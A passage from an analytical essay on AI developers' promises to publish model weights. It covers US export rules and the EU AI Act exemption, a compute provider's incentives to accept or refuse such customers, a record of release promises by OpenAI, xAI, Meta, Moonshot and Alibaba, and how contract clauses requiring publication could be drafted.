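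A more useful test for a release commitment would be whether the developer is still free *not* to publish. An official could check this in much the same way, by reading the developer's signed contracts to see what it would lose if it didn't publish.

### The end of the rule and what replaced it

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the compliance dates, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime. No provider therefore had to show that a customer's promise to publish was genuine, and there are no decisions on what proof would have been enough.

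The rule's entry in the official register, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), lists a planned regulation titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". This is evidence of a plan to formally repeal the rule, but not of the repeal itself. AGORA lists the rule as defunct, which fairly describes its practical effect.

On the same day in May, BIS issued guidance on existing rules that can still apply to cloud providers. A US provider may need a licence if it knows that a model it is helping to train will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China or certain other countries. These rules depend on who the customer is and what the model is for, so a promise to publish the weights does not remove the need for a licence.

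Members of Congress have also tried to close the gap that lets foreign companies rent chips they are not allowed to buy. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to extend export controls to the use of controlled chips over a network. Gibson Dunn says this gap had troubled BIS for several years. A control on remote access would apply to the training itself, so a developer could not avoid it by publishing the weights afterwards unless lawmakers or officials wrote an exemption. To write one, they would have to answer the question that BIS left open in 2025.

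The government has also continued to use export powers over models. A June 2026 export order affected Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both are closed models, so the order is little evidence of how officials would treat a developer that had promised to publish its weights.

### The European Union's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act also reduces the duties of some developers that publish their weights, but only once the weights are public. Article 53 requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's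 architecture and use, but the other two still apply. Developers based outside the EU that meet the same conditions also don't have to appoint a representative there.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret "free and open-source" strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires users above a certain size to get a separate licence. The developer also may not charge for access to the model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably not qualify because of its terms for large hosting companies. A developer could therefore publish its weights as promised and still not get the exemption.

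The exemption also excludes models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. This is low enough that the model promised by the EUROPA consortium may exceed it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. At its minimum size of 400 billion parameters, the model would pass 10^25 operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens, which is not much for a large modern model. If it used only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent models do, it could train on more tokens before reaching the threshold. The EU may therefore be paying for an open-weight model that does not qualify for the exemption.

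A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the training compute threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will pass it, which can be before training ends. But it does not have to declare in advance whether it will publish the weights. The Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, and the exemption then depends on what the developer has made public.

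This timing avoids most of the trouble in the American rule. If a developer plans to publish and skips the paperwork, but decides at the last moment to offer the model only through an API, it owes the same documentation as any other closed developer. It may find it hard to reconstruct how it trained the model a year earlier, so a prudent developer would keep records anyway, and calling itself open would save it little work. It would also owe the documentation if it opened an API in January and published the weights in June, because it would be offering a closed model in the months between. The duties fall on the company that places the model on the market, not on the compute provider, and they concern documents that the company can still write after changing its mind.

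The exemption in Article 53 gives a developer little reason to commit early to publishing weights, and outsiders can infer almost nothing from it about whether weights will be published months later. It makes publication slightly more attractive when the time comes, because the developer avoids preparing two sets of documents, but it doesn't apply to developers of the largest models.

### The White House testing framework

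The White House's August 2026 framework for testing AI models reportedly exempts open-weight models. Such an exemption can be hard to apply if officials test models before release, because the weights are still private then, even if the developer plans to publish them. Someone has to decide from the developer's stated plan whether the model needs testing, and the plan may change after that decision.

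A framework of this kind could end the exemption if a developer decided not to publish after all. A developer that had skipped the tests would then have to complete them before offering the model through an API. This would work better than in export law, because a developer can test a closed model late, but nobody can take back computing power after a training run. The threat would be weak, though, if the developer had already been using the model internally, or if testing took only a few weeks. A developer with a very valuable model would accept that delay and keep the weights private.

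## Why a compute provider may refuse the customer at the start

A compute provider whose legal position depends on whether the customer publishes the weights has to accept or refuse the customer before training begins. If a customer's failure to publish would cost the provider much more than it earns from the rental, refusing may be safer, even when the customer will probably publish.

### What the provider can see

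A provider knows who its customers are, how they pay, and how many chips they use for how long. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), it can probably also use billing records and basic data on how the hardware runs to tell a large training run from a finished model answering users, and it can use them to estimate the number of operations. The provider cannot currently check what data the customer trains on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data.

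The provider stores the weights on its own disks but may be unable to read them. According to *Compute Monitoring*, a law-journal article by Lu (2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption. Amazon's and Microsoft's customers can keep the keys. All three companies also offer "confidential computing", which runs a program in a sealed-off part of the hardware so that the operator cannot read the data even while the chips are using it. Contracts add further limits. Under the *Terms of Service* of CoreWeave, a cloud company, customers own whatever they create on its machines. CoreWeave reserves a right to access information to enforce its terms or obey the law, but that right is of little use if the file is encrypted and CoreWeave has no key.

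Even if a provider could read every file, it couldn't tell whether the customer will publish, because weights meant for the public look the same as weights meant for a private API.

A compute provider can use know-your-customer checks, which banks use against money laundering, to learn who is promising to publish a model's weights. That helps if the customer has a record of releases, but it doesn't show whether the customer will keep the promise. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. According to Lu, a report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* reports that the department believed many providers already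 collected the required information. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* lists Microsoft among those who had suggested such checks. President Trump has since revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the same proposal would have required providers to determine whether a customer might be training a model whose capabilities could help with cyberattacks. Lu objects that the draft did not explain how to determine this. A duty to judge whether a customer will publish the model's weights would be even harder to meet, since tests can at least measure a finished model's capabilities.

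*2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) predicted that the AI Diffusion Rule would make providers install monitoring software on machines they had previously rented out without it. This software might reveal that a customer was training a model above the limit, but the customer would still decide months later what to do with the weights.

### When the provider's power ends

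A seller of chips has no control over them after delivery, but a provider that rents them out can cut off a customer at any stage. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, regard this as a great advantage for regulators. It helps against a customer that breaks a rule during training, but a release commitment falls due after training ends. The table uses the invented dates from the export example, in which training runs from July to December and publication is due at the end of March.

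| Date | What the customer would lose if the provider cut it off | Has it broken its promise to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June, before signing | The whole run, unless another provider accepts it | No |
| 1 October, halfway through | The rest of the run, but not the checkpoints it has copied out | No |
| 31 December, end of training | Convenience in any further work on the model | No |
| 31 March, due date | Very little | Yes, if it has not published |

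A customer can copy the weights out quickly. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which can be transferred in about eleven minutes at ten gigabits per second. CoreWeave's terms make customers responsible for exporting any data they want to keep before their accounts close. A provider could write a contract allowing it to hold the weights until publication, which would be close to escrow, but it has no such right under ordinary terms.

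The provider could do serious damage by stopping the run in October, but it would have no grounds to, because the customer still says it will publish in March. Stopping would also lose it the rent for the remaining months. A customer that changed its mind in October would have a strong reason not to say so until January.

### The provider's inequality

Let M be the margin, meaning the profit that the provider makes on this customer beyond what it would earn by renting the same machines to somebody else. Let q be the probability that the customer publishes, and L the provider's loss if it does not. The provider accepts the customer if

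M ≥ (1 − q) × L

In an invented example, a customer brings in M = $8 million, and the provider loses L = $100 million if the customer doesn't publish. The provider accepts only if q, the chance of publishing, is at least 92%, which keeps the expected loss at or below $8 million. A customer with a 90% chance of publishing brings an expected loss of $10 million, so the provider should turn it away. The sincere developer discussed earlier, with a 56% chance of publishing, brings an expected loss of $44 million.

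When chips are scarce, the threshold rises. If another customer would pay nearly as much for the same machines without creating any legal risk, M might be only 2, and q would have to reach 98%.

The inequality also depends on publication removing all of the provider's risk. Publication would not have done that under the Diffusion Rule, because a customer might have sent an early checkpoint to its foreign parent and still published on time. If the provider expects to lose 5 on average even when the customer publishes, the condition becomes 8 ≥ (1 − q) × 100 + q × 5, and q has to be at least about 97%.

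### How unreliable customers shut out reliable ones

Suppose ten developers apply and make the same promise. Eight are sincere and likely to remain so, with a 98% chance of publishing. The other two have a 10% chance. If the provider could tell them apart, it would accept the eight and earn 8 from each, against an expected loss of 2. Since it can't, it has to go by the average chance of 80.4%. The expected loss is then 19.6 per customer, more than the 8 it would earn, so it refuses all ten. It would accept them only if at least 94 in every 100 applicants had the 98% chance of publishing.

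George Akerlof described this effect in the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, so the average gets worse and the price falls further. Trade can stop altogether, even though some buyers would pay a fair price for a car they knew was good. Akerlof also discusses medical insurance for older people, which is closer to the provider's case because the customer knows more than the seller. As the premium rises, healthier people stop buying, which leaves the people who cost the most to insure.

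A provider that raised its price instead of refusing would run into the same problem. To cover the expected loss on the ten applicants, it would have to charge each an extra 11.6. A developer that plans to give its model away probably expects to earn less from it, so it is more likely to drop out when the price rises. If four of the eight reliable developers leave, the average chance of publishing falls to 69% and the extra charge has to rise to 23.3. If all eight leave, the extra charge has to rise to 82.

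Akerlof mentions guarantees and brand names among the things that counteract the effect. A compute provider may therefore accept a developer with a long record of releases but refuse an equally sincere newcomer.

### Where the loss comes from

The provider would have to estimate L from several guesses. Suppose a customer that doesn't publish has a 50% chance of sending the weights abroad without a licence, the authorities then have a 40% chance of finding out and blaming the provider, and being blamed would cost the provider 500. L is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 500, or 100.

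The legal part of that cost can be large. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction for aiding an illegal export, which is the danger behind Red Flag 28. If officials counted the rental itself as the transaction, an $80 million contract could lead to a $160 million fine. A data-centre company could lose much more than that if it lost its validated status, and with it its supply of advanced chips abroad.

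A provider can't protect itself by asking no questions. Discussing BIS's May 2025 guidance, Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI Diffusion Rule* warns companies against "self-blinding", or deliberately avoiding information that might reveal a problem. According to A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded*, failing to investigate may increase the penalty. Foreign providers also risk being put on BIS's Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell them. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* points out that BIS may list foreign companies for training certain models, even if they have broken no export rule.

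Little of this now depends on publication, though, because the May guidance applies whether or not the customer publishes the weights. According to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), the guidance also covers Americans who knowingly support such training for companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

An ordinary commercial provider in late 2026 therefore mainly loses some reputation if a customer withholds its weights. If L is 5 and M is 8, the provider should accept every customer that pays, however unlikely the customer is to publish. The provider would again have a reason to refuse if a new law made an exemption depend on publication, or if the provider had given a large discount in exchange for open weights.

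### What could change the decision

In the earlier example, the developer's value from keeping the model closed (C) could be 10, 40, 90 or 300. Without a bond, the developer publishes in half of these cases. The table shows whether a provider with M = 8 and L = 100 would accept this developer under different arrangements, assuming the developer is always able to publish.

| Arrangement | Provider's remaining loss | Chance of publication needed | Actual chance | Accepts? |
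|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise alone | 100 | 92% | 50% | No |
| Developer agrees to repay 60 of the loss | 40 | 80% | 75% | No |
| Bond of 70, forfeited to the provider | 30 | 73% | 75% | Yes |
| Legal safe harbour that removes 90 of the loss | 10 | 20% | 50% | Yes |

An indemnity is an agreement to repay the provider's losses. It also makes withholding the weights more expensive for the developer, so publication becomes more likely. But it protects the provider only as far as the developer can pay, and it cannot restore a lost chip supply. CoreWeave's customers already warrant that their data, and their use of it, will not cause CoreWeave to break the law, so CoreWeave can sue them if that proves false.

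A bond avoids the problem of payment because the money is set aside in advance. In the earlier example, it took a bond of 250 to make the developer publish in every case. A much smaller bond is enough for the provider if it receives the forfeited money, because the bond both raises q and reduces L. With a bond of 70, the provider would still lose 30 if the developer withheld the weights, so it has no reason to hope for a breach. But the developer would still keep the most valuable model closed, so the smaller bond may not satisfy people who were waiting for the weights.

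A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects someone who has taken specified steps, such as obtaining a signed certificate from the customer. Export officials already use written assurances, such as the certificate that the Diffusion Rule required from chip buyers. According to Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*, the 2025 guidance treats it as a warning sign if a cloud company buying chips cannot affirm that its own customers are based outside China. An investigator can check where a company is based, but a company's statement that it intends to publish is much harder to prove false, even after the company has failed to do so.

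A safe harbour based on such a statement would lead providers to accept customers without making those customers any more likely to publish. In the table, the provider accepts a developer that will withhold its weights half the time, and the public bears the risk instead. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by protecting a provider only if the customer had backed its certificate with a bond or escrow.

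The government could also approve the customer in advance, as BIS could have done for data centres under the Diffusion Rule. An official would know no more than the provider about the customer's future intentions, but could attach conditions, and the approval would relieve the provider of the risk from the first day. Waiting for a decision would delay the model.

### Evidence of refusals

Nobody appears to have documented a case of a provider turning away a developer because it doubted the developer's promise to publish weights. The claim that providers would do so is an inference from their incentives. The lack of cases is weak evidence either way, because the rule that would have given providers the clearest reason to refuse never took effect, and companies seldom announce which customers they have turned away.

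Providers' contracts do not suggest that they worry about this. CoreWeave's clauses on suspension, cancellation and customer conduct deal with payment, lawful use and sanctions, and none addresses what the customer will do with a finished model. But those terms date from June 2022, before any of these rules existed, and a company renting a very large cluster would usually negotiate its own contract.

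Industry comments on the Diffusion Rule also focused on other issues. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) objected on behalf of the cloud company Oracle that the coming rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80%, impose government security standards on commercial data centres and take effect without consultation. The post does not mention customers that promise to publish model weights. The most direct support comes from lawyers. National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* concluded that the rule in effect restricted cloud providers by presuming that certain cloud services would lead to illegal exports. This gave providers a reason for caution, but they did not have to act on it.

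Providers are also under strong pressure to accept. A provider with idle chips loses money every day, and its sales staff may be satisfied with a letter of assurance that costs the customer nothing. Heim and Egan warn that strict American rules could send customers to providers in less regulated countries. A developer also needs only one provider to say yes. If five providers judge it independently and each has a 20% chance of finding it reliable enough, the chance that at least one accepts is 67%. A provider that accepts may do so only because it overestimated q.

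Instead of refusing, a cautious provider could demand payment in advance or limit the run to fewer operations than the legal threshold, since it can measure how many operations a run uses. Heim, Fist and colleagues point out that many leading AI companies own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do, so refusals would fall mainly on independent developers, particularly foreign ones.

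### A promise not to publish

A provider might instead fear publication, perhaps because it expects the government to restrict open weights or the public to blame it for misuse. The same inequality applies, with q as the chance that the customer keeps the weights private. The provider can't verify a promise of secrecy either, and it is in one way worse off than a provider that wants publication, because a developer that is late in publishing can still publish, but nobody can recall weights that are already public. The developer could break its promise on any day after training and claim that the weights were stolen.

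Large suppliers have mostly supported open weights in public. SiliconANGLE reported on an open letter in support of open-weight models whose signatories included Microsoft, which runs one of the largest clouds, and Nvidia. Political conditions could change their view. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* describes how the debate over open weights now involves export controls and threats of sanctions. If a provider believed a developer's promise to publish, either could give it reason to refuse that developer.

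## Public promises to release weights and what became of them

Most developers that have promised to publish weights have posted no bond and signed no contract, so they lose only reputation (R in the earlier inequality) if they break the promise. Companies have kept several of these promises, often later than people expected, and have let at least one lapse. Most of the kept promises were about models that already existed, so the developers knew what they were giving up when they promised.

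### OpenAI's founding statements

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In its first announcement, it wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". In its certificate of incorporation, it promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* states the commitment more strongly, as letting others use OpenAI's models, code and research freely. The original wording doesn't mention weights or give a date, and "when applicable" leaves the decision to OpenAI.

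The founders seem to have understood openness loosely. In a January 2016 email, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the laboratory got closer to building AI. Musk, then a co-founder and donor, answered "Yup". OpenAI made the email public in 2024, and until then outsiders had only the public statements to go by.

OpenAI (2024) explained its later choices in a comment to the US government. In 2019 it worried that people might use its GPT-2 model to write phishing emails, so it released the model in stages, publishing the full weights after it saw no significant misuse. In 2020 it sold access to GPT-3, a much more capable model, through an API instead. It said at the time that the revenue would help pay for its research and that an API would make it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI had safety reasons for holding back both models,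 but it had a product to sell only in the case of GPT-3. That doesn't prove that money decided the matter, since GPT-3 was also more capable. OpenAI continued to publish the weights of some other models, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, but kept its flagship models behind an API.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, after withdrawing an earlier suit in a state court. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he accused OpenAI of breaking commitments to open-source its large language models and to remain a non-profit, which he called a "founding agreement". OpenAI replied that no formal founding agreement existed.

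The two sides also disagreed about the $38 million that Musk had donated. Michigan Public (2026) reports that his lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that OpenAI had abandoned open source and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, answered that the money had come with no strings attached, so Musk had no charitable trust to enforce. (A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated money for the purpose for which the donor gave it.)

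The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation. *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, which was about timing. They found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing, which Fortune (2026) gives as three years. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (SiliconANGLE). Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

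The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI's statements bound it to anything. It does show that a vague promise is hard to reconcile with a legal time limit. If a developer promises weights by 31 March, everyone can tell on 1 April whether it kept the promise. OpenAI had set no date, so a plaintiff had to decide which of several events, spread over years, broke the promise. In August 2021, three years before the suit, OpenAI had already been selling access to GPT-3 for more than a year. A plaintiff who waits to be sure that a company has changed its mind may miss the deadline, but if they sue early, the company will probably say it still intends to publish.

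Musk was also better placed to sue than most people who rely on such promises. He had helped to found the organisation and given it millions of dollars, and he could pay for a long trial. A programmer who had built software in the hope of getting the weights would have had no donation to cite.

### Promises about particular models

OpenAI made a more definite promise on 31 March 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2, for release "in the coming months". On 10 June he said it would come later in the summer, not in June. On 11 July he postponed it again for more safety tests and gave no new date. OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, 127 days after the promise. Two days later it launched GPT-5, its new flagship, without publishing its weights.

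OpenAI's release is probably the best example of a large company publishing weights it had promised before the model was finished. But for a few weeks in July, outsiders could not have known whether the release was delayed or cancelled. The promise also never covered OpenAI's best model.

Musk's own company, xAI, has mostly promised to release older models. On 11 March 2024, less than two weeks after he first sued OpenAI, Musk said that xAI would open-source Grok "this week". It did so on 17 March, but it released a base model from October 2023, not the assistant customers were using. In February 2025 he said that xAI would publish each model once its successor was stable, which for Grok 2 probably meant within a few months. xAI released the Grok 2 weights on 23 August 2025, about a year after the model's launch. Musk then promised to release Grok 3 in "about 6 months", or around February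 2026, a year after its launch. Whether xAI met that date is unconfirmed.

A company gives up little by following such a rule. After a year, the value of keeping a model closed (C) is mostly gone because customers have moved to newer models. The company also controls the release date, because it decides when the successor is stable.

Alibaba appears to have let a promise lapse. In February 2025 its Qwen team previewed a reasoning model, QwQ-Max, and said an open-source launch of that model and Qwen2.5-Max was "planned soon". The team released a new family of open-weight models, Qwen3, in April, but by the end of the year it had published neither of the promised models. Few people had much reason to complain, because they could download the newer Qwen3 models instead.

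Similarly, Meta previewed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, in April 2025 but moved on without publishing it. Meta wrote at the time that it was "not yet releasing" the model because training had not finished, which hinted at a later release but did not clearly promise one. Its engineers reportedly struggled to make the model good enough. The inequality predicts that developers will withhold their most valuable models, but a developer may also drop a disappointing one because publishing it would hurt the developer's reputation (O would be negative). A bond would then force the company to publish weights that hardly anyone wanted.

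Moonshot made an unusually precise promise about Kimi K3. The company launched the model on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and said it would release the weights at the end of the month. The newsletter Interconnected confirms that Moonshot kept its promise, and NeuronFeed dates the release to 27 July, eleven days after the launch. The files took up 1.56 terabytes, and according to NeuronFeed, a user needs at least eight servers with eight chips each to run the model.

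Moonshot had good commercial reasons to keep its word. Interconnected reports that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones. When K3 came out, Moonshot didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted to use it and had to pause new sign-ups. Other companies could serve those customers only if they had the weights.

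### Meta's return to open weights

Meta has changed course twice in about two years under the same chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In July 2024 he published a long case for open-source AI, which he called "the world's best shot at harnessing this technology" for everyone's economic opportunity and security, according to the blog Intelligibberish. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark with closed weights, and the blog's author complained about the change.

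Before the closed launch of Muse Spark, Zuckerberg had suggested in a July 2025 public letter that Meta would be thoughtful about what to open-source, according to Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter*. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that on the day of the launch he said the Muse family would include "new open source models". He seems to have given neither a date nor a size for them.

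On 5 August 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2, which was also closed. On 10 August it published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish those of its flagship. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would open "a version of" Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". Zuckerberg himself said that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

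Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* calls this a five-day reversal and treats it as a reaction to some event rather than a planned strategy. That may be too strong, since Zuckerberg had mentioned open models in April. *Open Weight Durability* also doubts that Meta's new AI lab had always intended to release open-weight models. Nobody outside Meta can settle what it had intended, and someone waiting for the weights in August needed to know only what Meta would want in October.

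Meta published the weights on 15 October, 66 days after the promise, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.2. Meta gave this version extra safety training, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), so the public file differs from the model launched in August. The licence also has some commercial limits, whereas Muse Glimmer came under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta had promised only "a version", though a customer expecting the same model on Glimmer's terms would have been disappointed.

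Meta also stood to gain from making the promise in August. Sunil (2026) reports in *Meta to release new AI model’s weights* that Zuckerberg used the occasion to ask Washington for policies that would help American open-source developers compete with foreign ones. An analyst quoted in the article saw strong demand for non-Chinese open models, which Meta could meet because most of its American competitors sold closed ones.

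### Promises and results

Each delay in the table runs from the day of the promise. "Trained" means the developer was already offering the model, or a preview of it, when it made the promise.

| Developer and date of promise | Model and wording | Already trained? | What the developer published | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2015 | Technology in general, "when applicable" | No | Some models, including GPT-2, but not GPT-3 | No due date |
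| xAI, March 2024 | Grok, "this week" | Yes | An older base model | 6 days |
| xAI, February 2025 | Grok 2, within a few months | Yes | Grok 2 | About 6 months |
| Alibaba, February 2025 | QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max, "planned soon" | Yes | Neither by the end of 2025 | Apparently lapsed |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | An open-weight language model, "in the coming months" | No | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | 127 days |
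| Meta, April 2026 | "New open source models" in the Muse family | Unknown | Muse Glimmer, then Muse Spark Open | 124 days to the first |
| Moonshot, July 2026 | Kimi K3, by the end of the month | Yes | Kimi K3 | 11 days |
| Meta, August 2026 | "A version of" Muse Spark 1.2, "in coming weeks" | Yes | Muse Spark Open | 66 days |

Only two of these promises gave a specific date, and the developers met both. Both dates were less than three weeks away, and a company is more willing to name a date when the files are nearly ready, so this doesn't show that naming a date makes a company punctual. The companies that said "soon" or "in the coming months" took two to six months when they published at all, and it's hard to say that any of them was late.

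Only the two OpenAI promises, and perhaps Meta's from April 2026, came before training ended and so count as release commitments. The other five statements came when the model was already in use, so they are weak evidence about how a developer would act after promising to release weights in return for the computing power to train them.

Several developers protected their best product by promising to release a smaller or older model. Moonshot is the main exception. Meta is a partial one, since Muse Spark 1.2 was its flagship when it made the promise. Both companies' models were behind the leading closed models, so they had less to lose by publishing than OpenAI would have had with GPT-5.

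Safety is a common reason for delay and can be a good one, but it's the hardest one for outsiders to check. With GPT-2, OpenAI explained what it was waiting to learn and published the weights after seeing no significant misuse. When it delayed another release in July 2025, it named no date or condition for publishing, but published within a month. Axios reports that under Zuckerberg's August plan, Meta's independent board can approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether a release meets them. Axios doesn't mention the board having any power to make Meta publish a model that passes.

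### Mozilla's list of undelivered weights

Mozilla's chart of the ten highest-scoring models on 1 September 2026 includes the category "Weights promised, not shipped". Muse Spark 1.2 is the model most likely to be in it, because Meta had promised the weights three weeks before that date and published them six weeks after it. Kimi K3 no longer belonged there, since Moonshot had published its weights in July.

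A public list like this could make a promise slightly harder to break, because it reminds people that the weights are missing. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. Mozilla therefore has a motive to keep asking about the missing weights.

A chart of the top ten models is a poor way to track promises, because a model with promised weights will drop off it as better models arrive, whether or not its developer ever publishes them. If Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max had been on such a chart, it would have disappeared within months, and a reader comparing two editions might have thought the matter was settled. A more useful list would keep every promise, with its exact wording and date, until the developer published the weights or withdrew the promise.

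### Who punishes a broken promise

Reputation can enforce a promise only if people who notice a breach withhold something the developer wants. OpenAI's 2024 comment lists brand, recruiting and attracting outside developers among the reasons companies publish weights, which gives some idea of what a developer could lose by breaking a promise.

Outside programmers complain loudly when a company closes its models, but they can withhold little from it except their attention. They also seem quick to forgive. When Meta published Muse Glimmer after more than a year of moving away from open models, Hugging Face welcomed "great news from the OGs of open source LLMs". Seven hosting services offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. They had no reason to refuse a good model to punish its maker for past behaviour.

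Commentators remember a company's record for a long time. The headline of Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) goes on to call him "The Last Person You Should Trust To Deliver It". Meta delivered the promised weights two months later. The distrust may still have been reasonable given the company's record, and it's unclear whether it harmed Meta.

Customers care more about a model's quality than about whether its developer kept a promise to someone else. OpenAI faced years of criticism for closing its models, yet the University of Western Australia puts the company's 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion. OpenAI might have earned more with a better reputation for openness, but it could clearly withstand the damage.

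Compute providers and public funders have more power than any of these groups, because a developer may need them again for its next model. How much this is worth depends on how long the developer will go on needing them. Suppose that being trusted brings in v each time the developer makes a promise, and that after each model there is a probability p that it will need to make another. Ignoring interest, the reputation is worth

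R = v × (p + p² + p³ + …) = v × p / (1 − p)

With v at $10 million and p at 75%, R is $30 million, as in the earlier example. If O is $20 million, O + R is $50 million, so the developer publishes a model whose C is $40 million. Now suppose the model makes the company so rich that p falls to 50%. R falls to $10 million, O + R is only $30 million, and the developer withholds the same model. A very successful model therefore weakens a promise in two ways, since it raises C and makes the developer less dependent on other people's trust. For the developer to publish a model whose C is $90 million, R would have to be at least $70 million, which requires p to be at least 87.5%.

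By the same calculation, reputation should work better for a company such as Moonshot, which still needs other companies to host its models, than for one that can pay for everything itself. A new company that expects to make only one large model has almost no reputation to lose, and neither does one about to run out of money.

### Why a record of kept promises can mislead

A developer can keep every promise it makes by promising only what it already wants to publish. In the earlier example, O is 20 and C may be 10, 40, 90 or 300. If the developer waits until it has trained each model and knows C, it will promise to publish only the model for which C is 10 and will keep the other three closed. A developer that promised all four in advance would publish two, twice as many, but would break half its promises.

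A compute provider should judge a developer's record by how early the developer made each promise and how valuable the model turned out to be, rather than by how many promises the developer kept. xAI's release of Grok 2 a year after its launch is very weak evidence of what xAI would do with a new model that led the market. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is better evidence because OpenAI made the promise earlier, but at the time it was preparing a stronger model that it had never promised to publish.

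The public record is also incomplete, which probably makes developers look more reliable than they are. A company may tell its staff, a funder or a cloud provider that it plans to publish a model, then decide against it without an announcement, so outsiders never learn of the broken promise. Some public promises are also easy to miss, such as a line in a blog post about a preview, and journalists have little reason to follow up on a model that nobody is waiting for any more. Eight promises by five well-known companies therefore can't show how often developers keep their word, least of all small companies that promised weights privately in exchange for computing time.

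## Contracts, grants and licences that require publication

A release clause is a term in a contract, grant or licence that requires a developer to publish a model's weights by a certain date or when a certain event occurs. Public promises like Meta's and OpenAI's largely left the developer to decide what counted as keeping them. A release clause can define compliance in advance and give somebody the right to sue. But the developer will know much more about the finished model than the people who drafted the clause, and if the wording is loose, the developer may be able to comply while withholding the valuable part.

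### Which model

If a contract says only that the developer will "release the weights of the model", the developer could publish the base model, or perhaps even a checkpoint from halfway through training, and sell the finished assistant through an API.

An agreement should require the developer to publish whatever version it sells or uses itself, rather than its final or best checkpoint. The developer then can't weaken the public model without weakening its own product. Requiring the final checkpoint doesn't help much, because the developer decides which checkpoint is last, and the last is not always the best. Requiring the best checkpoint means agreeing on a test, and the developer may have a checkpoint that does well on that test and badly at most other things.

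A developer can also avoid publishing its newest model by changing the name. If the contract covers "Atlas 2", the developer can train Atlas 2 for another month, call the result "Atlas 3" and publish only the older version. The clause should therefore identify the model by the machines that trained it, and also cover anything the developer makes by training that model further. The coverage of later versions needs a time limit, because few developers would agree to publish all of them forever.

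A numerical limit gives the developer a reason to stop just short of it. If a clause applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the developer can stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and lose almost no quality. A size requirement can also be ambiguous. Cineca's notice for the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge gave a minimum of 400 billion parameters, but EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, asked for a "computational capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters". A smaller model might qualify under that wording, depending on who decides what is equivalent.

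### Which files

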